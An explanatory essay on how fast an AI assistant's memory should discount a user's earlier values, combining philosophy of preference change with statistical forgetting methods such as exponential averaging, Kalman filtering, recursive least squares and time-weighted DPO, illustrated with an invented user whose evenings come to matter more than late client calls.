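# How quickly an AI assistant should forget what a user valued before

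## What the question asks and why it has two parts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now keep information about their users from one conversation to the next. Some of it concerns what a user values, such as whether she is trying to save money or how much she minds working late. People's values change, and they seldom say so. Developers therefore have to decide how much weight an assistant should give a choice from last spring compared with one from yesterday. "Forgetting" here means giving old evidence less weight in present decisions, even if the assistant keeps the record.

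Both statistics and philosophy bear on how fast an assistant should forget what a user valued before. Statisticians study how to track a quantity that changes while they measure it, and philosophers ask whether the wishes you used to have should count at all in deciding what happens to you now.

The memory is mostly text. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which software extracts short statements about the user from her conversations, such as "she is vegetarian", and stores them as a list. At the start of each later conversation, it places the list in the model's input together with her new question. Some products are more selective. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for remembered context when that is likely to improve a response, and it can draw on past chats, files and connected email as well as saved notes. *HabitusMem*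 (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in most such stores, which use the same kind of entry for a disposition the user has confirmed many times and one she revealed once in passing.

### Dana's evenings

Dana is an invented user. For a year she tells her assistant that paid work comes before free evenings. About once a week, a late client call clashes with an evening off. Of the year's fifty clashes, she chooses the call in 45 and the evening in five. Then she starts choosing evenings. The assistant runs her calendar and answers routine requests from clients, so it often has to act on a guess about what she would want.

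If the assistant gives every recorded choice equal weight, the count after a month of free evenings is still 45 to 9 for work, and the assistant keeps accepting late calls. The count favors work until Dana has chosen the evening forty times in a row, which takes more than nine months.

Real systems make errors of this sort. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undoes an earlier one without saying so. In the opening example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then suggests a bike route has missed what the injury implies. The best model tested handled 55.2 percent of the test queries correctly. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the figure is better evidence that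 the problem exists than of how large it is today.

If the assistant relied only on Dana's latest choice, it would have concluded five times during the first year that she had turned against late work, once after each exception, and declined the next call each time, even though her values hadn't changed. Waiting for two free evenings in a row would make this mistake much rarer. If exceptions are independent, the chance that she chooses the evening in any two consecutive clashes is 1 in 100, which gives about one false alarm every two years. Waiting for three in a row would reduce that to about one every twenty years. But exceptions tend to cluster. When a friend stays for three weeks or Dana catches flu, three free evenings in a row are only weak evidence that her values have changed.

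A rule that waits longer produces fewer false alarms but reacts later to a real change. It isn't obvious which error is worse, because Dana loses money when a call is wrongly declined and an evening when one is wrongly accepted, and she may have changed her mind about how those losses compare.

### What does Dana value now?

This is a question of estimation. A value, in the sense needed here, is something a person cares about across many choices, such as income or free time. A preference ranks particular options, such as Thursday's client call and Thursday's dinner with friends, and it may express a value, a habit or a passing state. The assistant sees only what Dana says and picks, and has to work back from there to her values. Lu and colleagues write the task as a rule for revising a belief. For a finite list of states that Dana might be in, the rule comes to this:

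$$B_n(v) \propto L(x_n \mid v) \sum_{u} T(u \to v)\, B_{n-1}(u)$$

Here $v$ is a state she might be in at step $n$, and $u$ is one she might have been in a step earlier. Nobody observes either directly. $B_n(v)$ is the assistant's belief, the probability it gives to $v$; $T(u \to v)$ is the chance that she moves from $u$ to $v$ in one step; and $L(x_n \mid v)$ is how likely her latest word or choice, $x_n$, would be if she were in state $v$. The sum spreads the previous belief across the states she may have moved to since. The term in front then raises the probability of the states that fit her latest word or choice. In HabitusMem, the memory system that Lu and colleagues built, a language model writes the beliefs out as sentences, without computing the equation. The equation describes how a belief ought to respond to evidence.

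Forgetting comes from $T$. If $T$ allows for no change, last year's fifty choices always count in full. The more change it allows for, the less the assistant can learn from a choice made last March about what the user values today. The *evidential weight* of an old preference is how much we can learn from it about what the person values now. On this account, that weight depends on how readily people change, which is a matter of fact.

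Dana's run of free evenings could be *noise*, variation in what she says or chooses that reflects no lasting change in her values, such as when a friend visits or she has the flu. It could be *drift*, a gradual and lasting change. She might have chosen the free evening in one conflict out of ten last winter, three in ten by spring and eight in ten by autumn, with no single week marking the change. Or it could be a *break*, an abrupt and lasting change, as when a parent dies and the late calls stop mattering to her from one week to the next. After three evenings, the record may look the same in all three cases.

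Dana's choices may also have changed for good without any change in her values. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) gives the example of someone choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and then she clearly prefers it. She wanted a winning ticket all along, and only her information changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call such a preference derived, in contrast to a fundamental preference, which rests on no other preference. Dana may have paid off a loan. If so, she cares about financial security as much as ever, but one more late call does less for it. Similarly, the note about the injured cyclist's daily ride has become a *stale memory*, a stored statement that was once true and no longer is, but the cyclist may love cycling as much as before.

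Some economists have held that all apparent changes of taste are like this. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could explain even addiction and fashion. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reasons for thinking that preferences really do change:

- Many successful explanations of behaviour, from social imitation to parental influence, treat it as a change of preference.
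- Behaviour varies with bodily changes, such as those in hormones, blood sugar and age.
- Most people can recall wanting different things as children.
- Self-restraint is hard to make sense of unless a person's motives can change and she can plan for it.

The third reason is convincing on its own, at least for changes over decades. For an assistant, the dispute matters mainly for forecasting. If Dana's values are the same and her loan is gone, a new loan should bring the late calls back, but it may not if her values have drifted.

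*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) sorts changes in values by speed, duration and source, and gives an example for five of the combinations. The last column of the table describes each example using the terms above.

| Speed | Duration | Source | Pettigrew's example | Drift, break or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Lasting | No particular cause | Someone moves from the political left to the right while growing older | Drift |
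| Gradual | Lasting | Own choice | Someone who values self-direction joins the police and becomes more conformist | Drift |
| Abrupt | Lasting | Outside | A diagnosis of serious illness changes what a patient cares about | Break |
| Abrupt | Lasting | Own choice | A new parent comes to value time with family over time with friends | Break |
| Abrupt | Brief | Own choice | Someone logs on to social media for five minutes and then wants thirty | Noise |

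The last row is a case of temptation, which raises the separate question of whether an earlier choice may bind a later self. The list leaves out brief changes with outside causes, such as Dana's flu, which an assistant will encounter often. The assistant has to estimate the speed and duration of a change, and knowing its source can help. For example, a new baby is better evidence of a lasting change than a bad week at the office.

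### Do her earlier values still count?

Suppose Dana, rested and in no hurry, explains that free evenings now matter more to her than extra pay. She is right about herself, and the assistant knows it, so it no longer has to estimate what she values. Her choices last year therefore have no evidential weight. We can still ask whether the fact that she put work first last year gives the assistant any reason to protect her working time now. This is a question about the *authority* of a preference, meaning how much it counts in deciding what to do for the person, apart from what it shows about the present.

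Many people will say at once that values a person has abandoned should get no weight. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision for oneself partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew (2018) disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He describes Blandine, who for years wanted above all to play in a band but recently dropped that wish completely and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Pettigrew holds that she may give her abandoned values some weight, while on Brandt's view she should give them none. The two philosophers could agree on every fact about what Blandine wants today and still advise her differently, so a better estimate of her current values would not settle the disagreement.

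For such decisions, Pettigrew represents how much a person values each outcome by a utility, and he has her choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. To apply this to Dana, leaving out her future selves, suppose she now values a free evening at 10 and a late call at 6, and last year she valued the evening at 2 and the call at 9. With a weight $w$ on last year's utilities and $1-w$ on today's, the evening scores $10-8w$ and the call $6+3w$. The evening wins by 10 to 6 at $w=0$ and by 8 to 6.75 at $w=1/4$. The two are level at $w=4/11$, and the call wins by 7.5 to 6 at $w=1/2$. The four utilities stay fixed, so the assistant knows the same things about Dana in each case, and only the authority of her earlier values differs. The calculation assumes that last year's utilities and today's can be measured on a common scale. That assumption is open to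 dispute, and Pettigrew gives it a chapter.

Engineers tend to fix $w$ without discussing it. Lu and colleagues, for example, score a memory by how badly the resulting action serves a user in her current state. Her earlier states affect the score only as evidence about her current one, which amounts to setting $w$ to zero. This is a sensible default, but no data about Dana could show whether it is right.

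Doctors face a starker version of this problem. A woman who identifies deeply with her intellect writes down, while fully competent, that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Later she has dementia, enjoys gardening and music, and no longer has that wish. Her family may know precisely what she wanted then and what she enjoys now, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, philosophers still disagree about which should govern her care. Some of the arguments for following the earlier wishes do not apply to Dana, because they depend on the patient having lost the capacity to run her own life.

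The two questions are easy to confuse in a working assistant because the answers to both can show up in how much the old record influences the next decision. If an assistant still accepts late calls three months after Dana's change, it may be slow to notice the change, or its designers may have thought that her values from last year should still count. Her calendar looks the same either way, but more evidence of the change would help only if the assistant is slow to notice it.

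### Fading a record and deleting it

Reducing the weight of a record is different from erasing it, and the assistants on the market offer both. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option, OpenAI explains, reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, pausing memory keeps the existing entries but stops their use, while resetting it deletes them permanently. Erasure can take more than one step, because in both products a memory drawn from a conversation can survive as a separate entry after the user deletes the conversation.

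If Dana's free evenings last only three months, an assistant that gave the old record of her preferences less weight can restore it and be right about her again within days. An assistant that erased the record has to relearn those preferences from the beginning. Dana may still have good reasons to want the record erased, such as privacy, that don't depend on whether it is still accurate.

A request to stop using a piece of information is also poor evidence that the information is out of date. Lu and colleagues mark a belief as superseded when a later preference has replaced it, and as retracted when the user has asked the assistant to stop using it, which does not make the belief false. Dana might be tired of hearing about her work ethic and still put work first. Erasure also affects authority, because an assistant that no longer has a record of her year of work-first choices cannot give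 those choices any weight, whether or not they deserve it.

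## Fading old evidence at a steady rate, and how to set the rate

The simplest estimate of what Dana values is the average of everything she has shown so far. Suppose that after each clash between a late call and a free evening, her assistant scores how strongly she leaned toward the call, from 0 (she wouldn't consider it) to 10 (she took it without a second thought). For a year, or fifty clashes, the scores scatter around 8. Then her values change abruptly, and the scores scatter around 3. The scatter is noise, including the assistant's misreadings of what she says.

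The assistant can update this average without storing the scores. If $m_{n-1}$ is the average of the first $n-1$ scores and $x_n$ is the newest one, then

$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(x_n - m_{n-1})$$

The term in parentheses is the gap between the new score and the current estimate. The fraction in front of it, here $1/n$, is the *gain*, and it falls as the record grows. Dana's second score closes half of the gap, and her fiftieth closes a fiftieth of it. No simple method does better than this average for a quantity that never changes. But like the equal-weight count of Dana's choices, the average is slow to reflect a change. After fifty scores around 8, it takes 450 scores around 3, or almost nine years of clashes, to bring the average 90 percent of the way to its new level.

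### Holding the gain constant

The obvious repair is to stop the gain from falling. With a constant gain $g$ the update becomes

$$m_n = m_{n-1} + g\,(x_n - m_{n-1}) = (1-g)\,m_{n-1} + g\,x_n$$

The newest score has weight $g$, the one before it $g(1-g)$, the one before that $g(1-g)^2$, and so on. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted average. Each new score multiplies the weight of all past evidence by $\lambda = 1-g$, the *forgetting factor*. The *half-life*, the number of new scores after which an old one counts half as much, is $\ln 0.5/\ln\lambda$, or 6.6 scores for a gain $g$ of 0.1 and 1.9 for a gain of 0.3.

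A larger gain makes the estimate faster and also less steady. Let $r$ be the variance of the noise in a single score. At each step a fraction $1-g$ of the old error survives and a fraction $g$ of the new score's noise comes in, so the variance $V$ of the estimate settles where $V=(1-g)^2V+g^2r$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{g}{2-g}\,r$$

After $n$ scores at a new level, the estimate has on average covered $1-(1-g)^n$ of the distance to that level. The table applies these formulas. Its last column gives the share of the time that noise alone pushes the estimate below 5 for a less decided user, whose true score stays at 6. Below 5, the assistant would start declining calls that she wants. The noise in that column follows a bell curve with variance 4, so a typical score is off by two points.

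| Method | Share of noise variance kept | Scores needed to cover 90% of a shift | Time on the wrong side of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, after 50 scores | 2% | 450 | under 0.1% |
| Constant gain of 0.1 | 5% | 22 | 1.5% |
| Constant gain of 0.3 | 18% | 7 | 12% |
| Latest score only | 100% | 1 | 31% |
| Average of the last 19 scores | 5% | 18 | 1.5% |

Any choice of gain involves a trade-off between delay and errors. Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the delay after Dana's change by two thirds, but makes the assistant wrong about the undecided user eight times as often.

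The last row is a *sliding window*, which counts recent scores equally and ignores the rest. A window of 19 is exactly as steady as a gain of 0.1. After a shift, the window finishes adjusting sooner, but the fading average is closer to the new value for the first fifteen scores because it gives the newest evidence the most weight. The window also handles unusual scores awkwardly. If Dana has the flu and scores a 1, the estimate drops by about 0.4. It jumps back up by the same amount 19 clashes later, when that score leaves the window, even if nothing happened that week. With a fading average, the effect of the flu week wears off gradually.

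The same trade-off appears in engineering. In *Real-time system identification of superconducting cavities with a recursive least-squares algorithm*, Ziemann (2023) simulated tracking two properties of a cavity that accelerates particles. He wrote the forgetting factor as $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the horizon, the number of measurements over which old ones fade. When both properties doubled partway through the run, a horizon of 100,000 measurements followed the change but gave a noisy trace, while a horizon of 500,000 gave a much smoother trace that responded far later. The error bars shrink only with the square root of the horizon, so halving them requires a horizon four times as long.

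Ziemann also made one property swing back and forth. When each swing took about as long as the horizon, the estimated swings were only a tenth of the true size, and he concluded that the method can recover swings lasting a few times longer than the horizon. Dana might well have a seasonal cycle, working harder before the tax deadline and easing off in summer. With weekly scores and a gain of 0.1, the assistant's estimate would capture about 64 percent of her yearly swing and lag it by about six weeks. With a gain of 0.02, it would capture about 16 percent, and the assistant would treat her as nearly the same all year.

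### Several values behind one choice

A single score rarely reflects a single value. One late call pays well and takes half an hour, and another pays little and takes up the whole evening. *Recursive least squares* is the standard way to split the evidence. "Least squares" means choosing the estimates that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible, and "recursive" means revising them after each observation without going back over the whole record. To add forgetting, one multiplies each squared error by $\lambda$ once for every step of its age. Bruce, Goel and Bernstein (2020), in *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting*, give the resulting updates, which for one score at a time are

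$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + P_{k+1}\,\phi_k^{T}\,(y_k - \phi_k\theta_k)$$

$$P_{k+1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P_k - \frac{P_k\,\phi_k^{T}\phi_k\,P_k}{\lambda + \phi_k P_k\,\phi_k^{T}}\right)$$

Here $y_k$ is the score at step $k$. The row $\phi_k$ lists the features of the choice, such as the fee and the hours it takes, and the superscript $T$ turns the row into a column. The column $\theta_k$ holds the current estimate of each feature's weight, which is how much that feature matters to Dana, so $\phi_k\theta_k$ is the predicted score and the term in parentheses is the prediction error. The matrix $P_k$ records how uncertain the estimates still are, with large diagonal entries for weights the assistant knows poorly. The product $P_{k+1}\phi_k^{T}$ is the gain, which now has one number for each feature.

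The second equation is easier to grasp turned upside down:

$$P_{k+1}^{-1} = \lambda P_k^{-1} + \phi_k^{T}\phi_k$$

The inverse of $P$ measures how much information the assistant has. Each step fades the old information by a factor of $\lambda$ and adds what the new choice reveals.

Suppose the assistant currently estimates that every \$100 of fee adds 2 points to Dana's score and every hour of lost evening subtracts 1. For a call that pays \$300 and takes two hours, it predicts $6-2=4$, but her actual score is 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 and both diagonal entries of $P$ are 0.1, with zeros elsewhere, the gains are 0.133 for the fee and 0.089 for the hours. The error of $-3$ lowers the fee's weight from 2 to 1.6 and the weight of an hour from $-1$ to about $-1.27$. The assistant can't tell from one choice whether Dana has come to care less about money or more about her evenings, so the update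 attributes part of the error to each. A later call with a high fee and almost no lost time would help separate the two.

Without forgetting ($\lambda=1$), the uncertainty in $P$ can only shrink, and the gains shrink with it. Zhang (2022), in *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation*, shows that the estimates eventually stop updating. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, describe the same problem and use "forgetting" for any method that keeps $P$ from only shrinking. The methods they survey include fading at a constant rate, fading at a variable rate, fading only in some directions, and resetting $P$.

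When there is only one thing to estimate, the equations reduce to the fading average, except that the first scores get more weight. If the assistant begins knowing nothing and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the gain is 1 for the first score, 0.53 for the second and 0.15 for the tenth, and it continues to fall toward 0.1. A new user's first scores therefore count almost as they would in a plain average, so the assistant doesn't spend weeks treating her like the default customer.

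Bruce and colleagues prove that if the true weights never change, an estimate made with a constant forgetting factor converges to them only if the factor is 1. With any lower factor, some error remains however long the record. They also give a factor that rises toward 1 quickly enough for the error to vanish, but an assistant using it would adapt to changes more slowly with each year of use, much as it would with a plain average. No factor is therefore safe for a user who might or might not change, so the developer needs some idea of how fast people's values change.

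### The best gain for a value that drifts

One simple kind of drift has an exact answer. Suppose that between one clash and the next, Dana's true score moves up or down by a random amount that follows a bell curve with variance $q$, and that each observed score differs from the true one by noise that follows a bell curve with variance $r$. The first curve gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and the second gives the likelihood of a score, which are the two things the previous section's rule for revising beliefs requires. The assistant's belief then stays a bell curve too, so the assistant needs to store only its mean and variance. Engineers call this procedure a *Kalman filter*.

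Let $P$ be the variance of the assistant's belief just before a new score arrives. The best gain is

$$K = \frac{P}{P+r}$$

which is large when the assistant is unsure of its estimate and small when the score is unreliable. Learning from the score reduces the variance to $(1-K)P$, or $Pr/(P+r)$. Before the next clash, drift adds $q$. After a while the reduction and the addition balance, so that

$$P = \frac{Pr}{P+r} + q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P^2 - qP - qr = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4qr}}{2}$$

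With $r=4$ and $q=0.04$, Dana's true score typically moves by 0.2 between clashes and by about 1.4 points over a year. The formula gives $P=0.42$ and a gain of about 0.095, so an old score loses half its weight after about 7 new ones. The assistant should forget with a half-life of under two months, even though Dana is changing slowly, because her scores from last winter reflect slightly different values and seven or eight recent ones already average out much of the noise.

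When drift is slow compared with noise, $P$ is close to $\sqrt{qr}$ and the gain $K$ is close to $\sqrt{q/r}$, so the length of the memory, $1/K$, is close to $\sqrt{r/q}$. In the table, $r$ is fixed at 4 and the drift varies.

| Drift variance $q$ | Typical movement in 50 clashes | Best gain | Half-life in scores | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.1 points | 0.010 | 69 | 0.2 |
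| 0.01 | 0.7 points | 0.049 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 1.4 points | 0.095 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 0.16 | 2.8 points | 0.18 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 7 points | 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

For a user whose drift variance is a hundredth of Dana's, the assistant needs a memory ten times as long. Memory length should also grow with the square root of the noise, $r$. If the assistant's readings of Dana became noisier and $r$ rose from 4 to 16, it should remember about twice as far back.

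The assistant isn't given $q$ and $r$, but in principle it could estimate them from the differences between Dana's scores. The squared difference between two scores taken $k$ clashes apart averages $2r+kq$, which for Dana is 8.04 for neighboring scores and 10 for scores a year apart. Squared differences vary so much that telling 10 from 8 with ordinary confidence would take about 200 independent pairs of scores, more than a year with Dana supplies. A developer would have to pool data from many users or use a rate from research on how fast people's values change, and either rate would be wrong for some users.

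The rate needn't be exact. With Dana's numbers, the best gain leaves a typical error of 0.62 points. Halving the gain to 0.05 raises the error to 0.69, and doubling it to 0.2 raises it to 0.72, which is only 11 to 16 percent worse. Bruce and colleagues, however, write that the performance of recursive least squares is often extremely sensitive to the forgetting factor, and that people usually find a good one by trial and error. Both can be true because Dana's case involves a single quantity that wanders at random and yields a score every week, while the parameters in their example change abruptly. A developer can set the rate roughly as long as the user's values drift and the user keeps supplying evidence, but either condition can fail.

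### When the user says nothing

Suppose Dana takes a twenty-week sabbatical and no clashes come up. Nothing suggests that she has changed in either direction, but she has had time to change, so her assistant should be less sure of what she values.

The Kalman filter handles silent weeks correctly. With no score to learn from, it leaves the estimate where it was and applies only the drift term, which raises the variance of the assistant's belief from 0.38 just after the user's last score to 1.18 after twenty weeks. When she comes back, her first score gets a gain of 0.23 instead of the usual 0.095. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) applies this scheme to training language models, where the drifting quantity is how hard each practice problem is for a model that keeps improving. The filter maintains an estimate for every problem but runs the update step only for those the trainer used.

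Fading old evidence over time should make the assistant quicker to learn and readier to ask, without changing its best guess. If a memory system stored "leans toward work: 8 out of 10" and moved the number a tenth of the way toward a neutral 5 each week, it would stand at 5.4 after the sabbatical. The assistant would then treat Dana as almost indifferent between work and evenings, which she has never been.

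A fading average avoids this particular error. If the weight of every old score falls by the same factor, their weighted average doesn't move. But the loss of confidence goes much too fast. With no new information, $\phi_k$ is zero and the second update equation shrinks to $P_{k+1}=P_k/\lambda$, which is compound growth. Under random drift the variance grows by the same small amount each week. The difference is slight over a fortnight and enormous over a year:

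| Weeks of silence | Gain on the next score, Kalman filter | Gain on the next score, forgetting factor 0.9 applied weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

If Dana stopped using the assistant for a year, the weekly forgetting factor would let one new score override nearly everything it had learned about her. If she had the flu in her first week back, the assistant would conclude that she had given up late work.

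Control engineers call this *covariance wind-up*. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) explains that parts of the matrix $P$ can grow without limit under exponential forgetting. The method's usual guarantees require persistent excitation. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) defines this, in effect, to mean that for some fixed number of steps, every stretch of that length contains at least a minimum amount of information about every parameter. A test engineer can meet this condition by shaking the machine, but an assistant has to rely on the choices its user happens to face.

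Wind-up can occur even when Dana isn't away. Suppose the assistant also estimates how much she minds long flights, and she doesn't travel for a year. Because one factor fades all the evidence, each of the fifty clashes about late calls multiplies the uncertainty about flights by $1/\lambda$ without providing any evidence about flights. By the end of the year, the assistant has a good estimate of how much she minds late calls, but its estimate for flights is so uncertain that a single new observation could change it drastically.

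One repair, SIFt-RLS, forgets only in the directions where new information arrives, so a year of evening calls would leave the assistant's knowledge about flights unchanged. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) modifies the fading to prevent wind-up while keeping its speed. These fixes are sensible for machines, but protecting old knowledge completely goes too far for a person, because Dana's feelings about flights may have changed during a year in which she never mentioned them. Modest growth in uncertainty, as in the Kalman filter, fits her better. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), which deals with wind-up in robots, warns that regulating $P$ to keep it in bounds makes it a less trustworthy measure of the estimate's actual error. An assistant that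 used a regulated $P$ to decide whether to check with Dana would have the same problem.

All of this assumes that Dana's silence is unrelated to her values, which is sometimes wrong. If she talked about marathon training every week and then stopped, her silence is evidence that she is no longer training, since she would probably have mentioned it otherwise. The assistant then needs to estimate how likely she would be to stay quiet if she were still training and if she had stopped, and a forgetting factor doesn't provide those estimates.

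The rate of fading also depends on what counts as a step. People change over time, while noise comes with each observation. If the assistant fades the record once per remark, a week in which Dana complains about the same client five times ages everything else in her record by five steps. A Kalman filter can treat the two separately by adding drift for the days that have passed and applying the gain once per remark, though five complaints about one client are still not independent pieces of evidence.

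### Values that move at different speeds

Dana's thrift may hardly change in a decade, while her appetite for travel rises and falls within a year. If thrift has the drift variance in the first row of the drift table (0.0004) and travel has the one in the fourth (0.16), their best gains are 0.01 and 0.18. An assistant that must use one gain for both might settle on 0.05. The typical error would then be 63 percent larger than necessary for thrift, because the estimate reacts too much to noise, and 48 percent larger for travel, because the estimate reacts too slowly to real changes.

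*A New Recursive Least-Squares Method with Multiple Forgetting Schemes* (Fraccaroli, Peruffo and Zorzi, 2015) addresses this problem for machines. Its opening example is a heavy truck whose control system must estimate both the truck's mass, which stays almost constant during a trip, and the slope of the road, which changes. The method gives each parameter its own forgetting factor. It also needs a rate for fading what the system has learned about two parameters jointly, and the version that tracked best in the paper's tests uses the faster of the two rates. Dana's case shows why this is reasonable, since what the assistant learned about how she trades thrift against travel goes out of date as soon as either one changes.

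In 500 simulated runs with two fast and two slow parameters, the best single factor was between the factors that suited each group, and it tracked the true values worse than the three new methods did. The new methods also predicted the next measurement about 5 points better on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect. This prediction result is weaker than it looks, because Fraccaroli and colleagues chose the factors in each run by how well they predicted that same run, and two adjustable factors can nearly always fit a record at least as well as one. The tracking result doesn't have this problem, because the factors weren't chosen by how well they tracked the true values. Fraccaroli and colleagues say that choosing the factors is the hard part, and it would be harder still for an assistant with dozens of values per user.

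One could instead set the rate from the data. Bruce and colleagues replace the constant $\lambda$ with a factor that can differ at every step, so that forgetting speeds up after a run of large prediction errors and slows down after a run of small ones. *PEARL* (2026) applies this idea to language models and treats different preferences separately. A small network of about 100,000 parameters learns what each user likes in a response. When its prediction errors are surprisingly high, the system adds uncertainty only about the features involved. If a user's taste in humor changes, the assistant doesn't also have to relearn how much detail she wants.

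The method relies on prediction errors to show which preference has changed, but they don't always do so. Among PEARL's simulated users whose preferences had shifted, prediction error stayed correlated with preference strength for helpfulness, fluency and factual accuracy, but not for the other two categories, creativity and values. This was only one test, but values are what an assistant most needs to get right here.

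### Fading the data that train a language model

The methods so far estimate a few numbers about one person, but developers face the same problem on a larger scale when they train a language model on preferences collected over months or years. A common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where somebody has marked which one they preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Ordinary DPO gives a judgment from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If opinion has changed in between, DPO treats the difference as noise around a fixed preference that nobody holds.

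Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a forgetting factor, which they write as $\gamma$. They call the result non-stationary DPO. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'\mid x_i)}\right)$$

In this formula $x_i$ is a prompt, $a_i$ is the response that someone preferred at time $t_i$, and $a_i'$ is the one they rejected. The model in training gives a response the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the model before this training gave it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\tau$ scales the comparison between these two probabilities, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two responses' scaled comparisons into a probability that $a_i$ is preferred. Only the factor in front of the logarithm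 differs from ordinary DPO. If $T$ is the present, a judgment from the latest step has weight 1, one from the step before has weight $\gamma$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary DPO.

To choose $\gamma$, Son and colleagues don't assume random drift. They assume a *drift budget* $B$, a ceiling on the total distance that the true preference parameters travel over the whole period:

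$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\right\rVert \le B$$

Here $\theta^*_t$ is the set of parameters that best fits people's preferences at time $t$. People may spend the budget on one sudden jump or on a thousand small steps. For a model with $d$ parameters whose log-probabilities are linear in its features, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one when

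$$\gamma = 1-\left(\frac{B}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

If $B=1$, $d=4$ and $T=100$, the fraction is $1/400$, its square root is 0.05, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A judgment then loses half its weight every 13.5 steps, so by step 100 a judgment from the first step has less than 1 percent of its original weight.

Both the budget rule and the Kalman result call for longer memory when drift is slower, but by different amounts. If each step of drift is a quarter as large, the Kalman memory for slow drift becomes about four times as long, while the budget rule's memory only doubles. The Kalman result assumes random steps, which partly cancel. The budget has to cover people whose values move in one direction the whole time, or all at once, so the budget rule forgets faster when drift is slow enough.

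When preferences drift, Son and colleagues' limit on the shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of judgments, whereas comparable limits for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the limit therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for fixed preferences. Their proof also assumes that the developer knows $B$ and that every time step has some data. The second assumption is usually harmless for a company with thousands of raters, but it fails for a single user who gives no judgments for months.

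Son and colleagues ran their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They made preferences drift over 100 time steps and measured how often the trained model ranked two new responses the way people would at the end of the period. In one test, survey opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Ordinary DPO got about 55 percent of the rankings right, and the version with forgetting got more than 60 percent. In another test, two automatic judges supplied the labels, and the second replaced the first at step 51, 66 or 81. Ordinary DPO did worse the later the switch came and the more the judges disagreed. At the extreme, when most of its data came from the first judge, it trailed the version with forgetting by as much as 20 percentage points. When preferences didn't drift, the two methods did equally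 well.

They also tried writing each judgment's time step into the prompt, without changing the weights. This made no meaningful difference. Apparently, a model of this kind can't work out from dates alone that older judgments should count for less, although a stronger model might do better.

The experiments make a good case for fading old training data, but they are easier for the method than a real user would be. The drift came from swapping one country or one judge for another, so no person in them changed her mind. In a third set of tests, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ using the step at which the switch took place. A switch at step 81, for example, would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.76. Knowing when people changed solves most of the problem, so the tests with the two judges and with the survey opinions, which used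 0.95 throughout, are fairer.

They also found that the exact value of $\gamma$ mattered little. In a small artificial problem with eight parameters, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for any factor from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window did about as well when its length matched the stable period at the end, but it was more sensitive to a bad choice of length. This result is a poor guide for a single user, because the artificial problem had twenty judgments in every time step, so even a factor of 0.5 left the equivalent of forty to learn from. Dana supplies only one a week, so at 0.5 her assistant would be relying on the equivalent of about two.

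Later work has mostly moved from fixed datasets to learning during use, which Son and colleagues had left for later. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) keeps training a model on its exchanges with a user. After 50 interactions with a profile that liked short, casual answers, the updated model's responses beat the original's more than 85 percent of the time. The same method learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions without losing the earlier ones. Someone who edits text with an assistant may reach 50 interactions in a morning, but it takes a year to collect 50 of the clashes that reveal what Dana thinks of late calls. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) addresses a much shorter timescale, building decay into preference training so that a model keeps up with changes within one long conversation.

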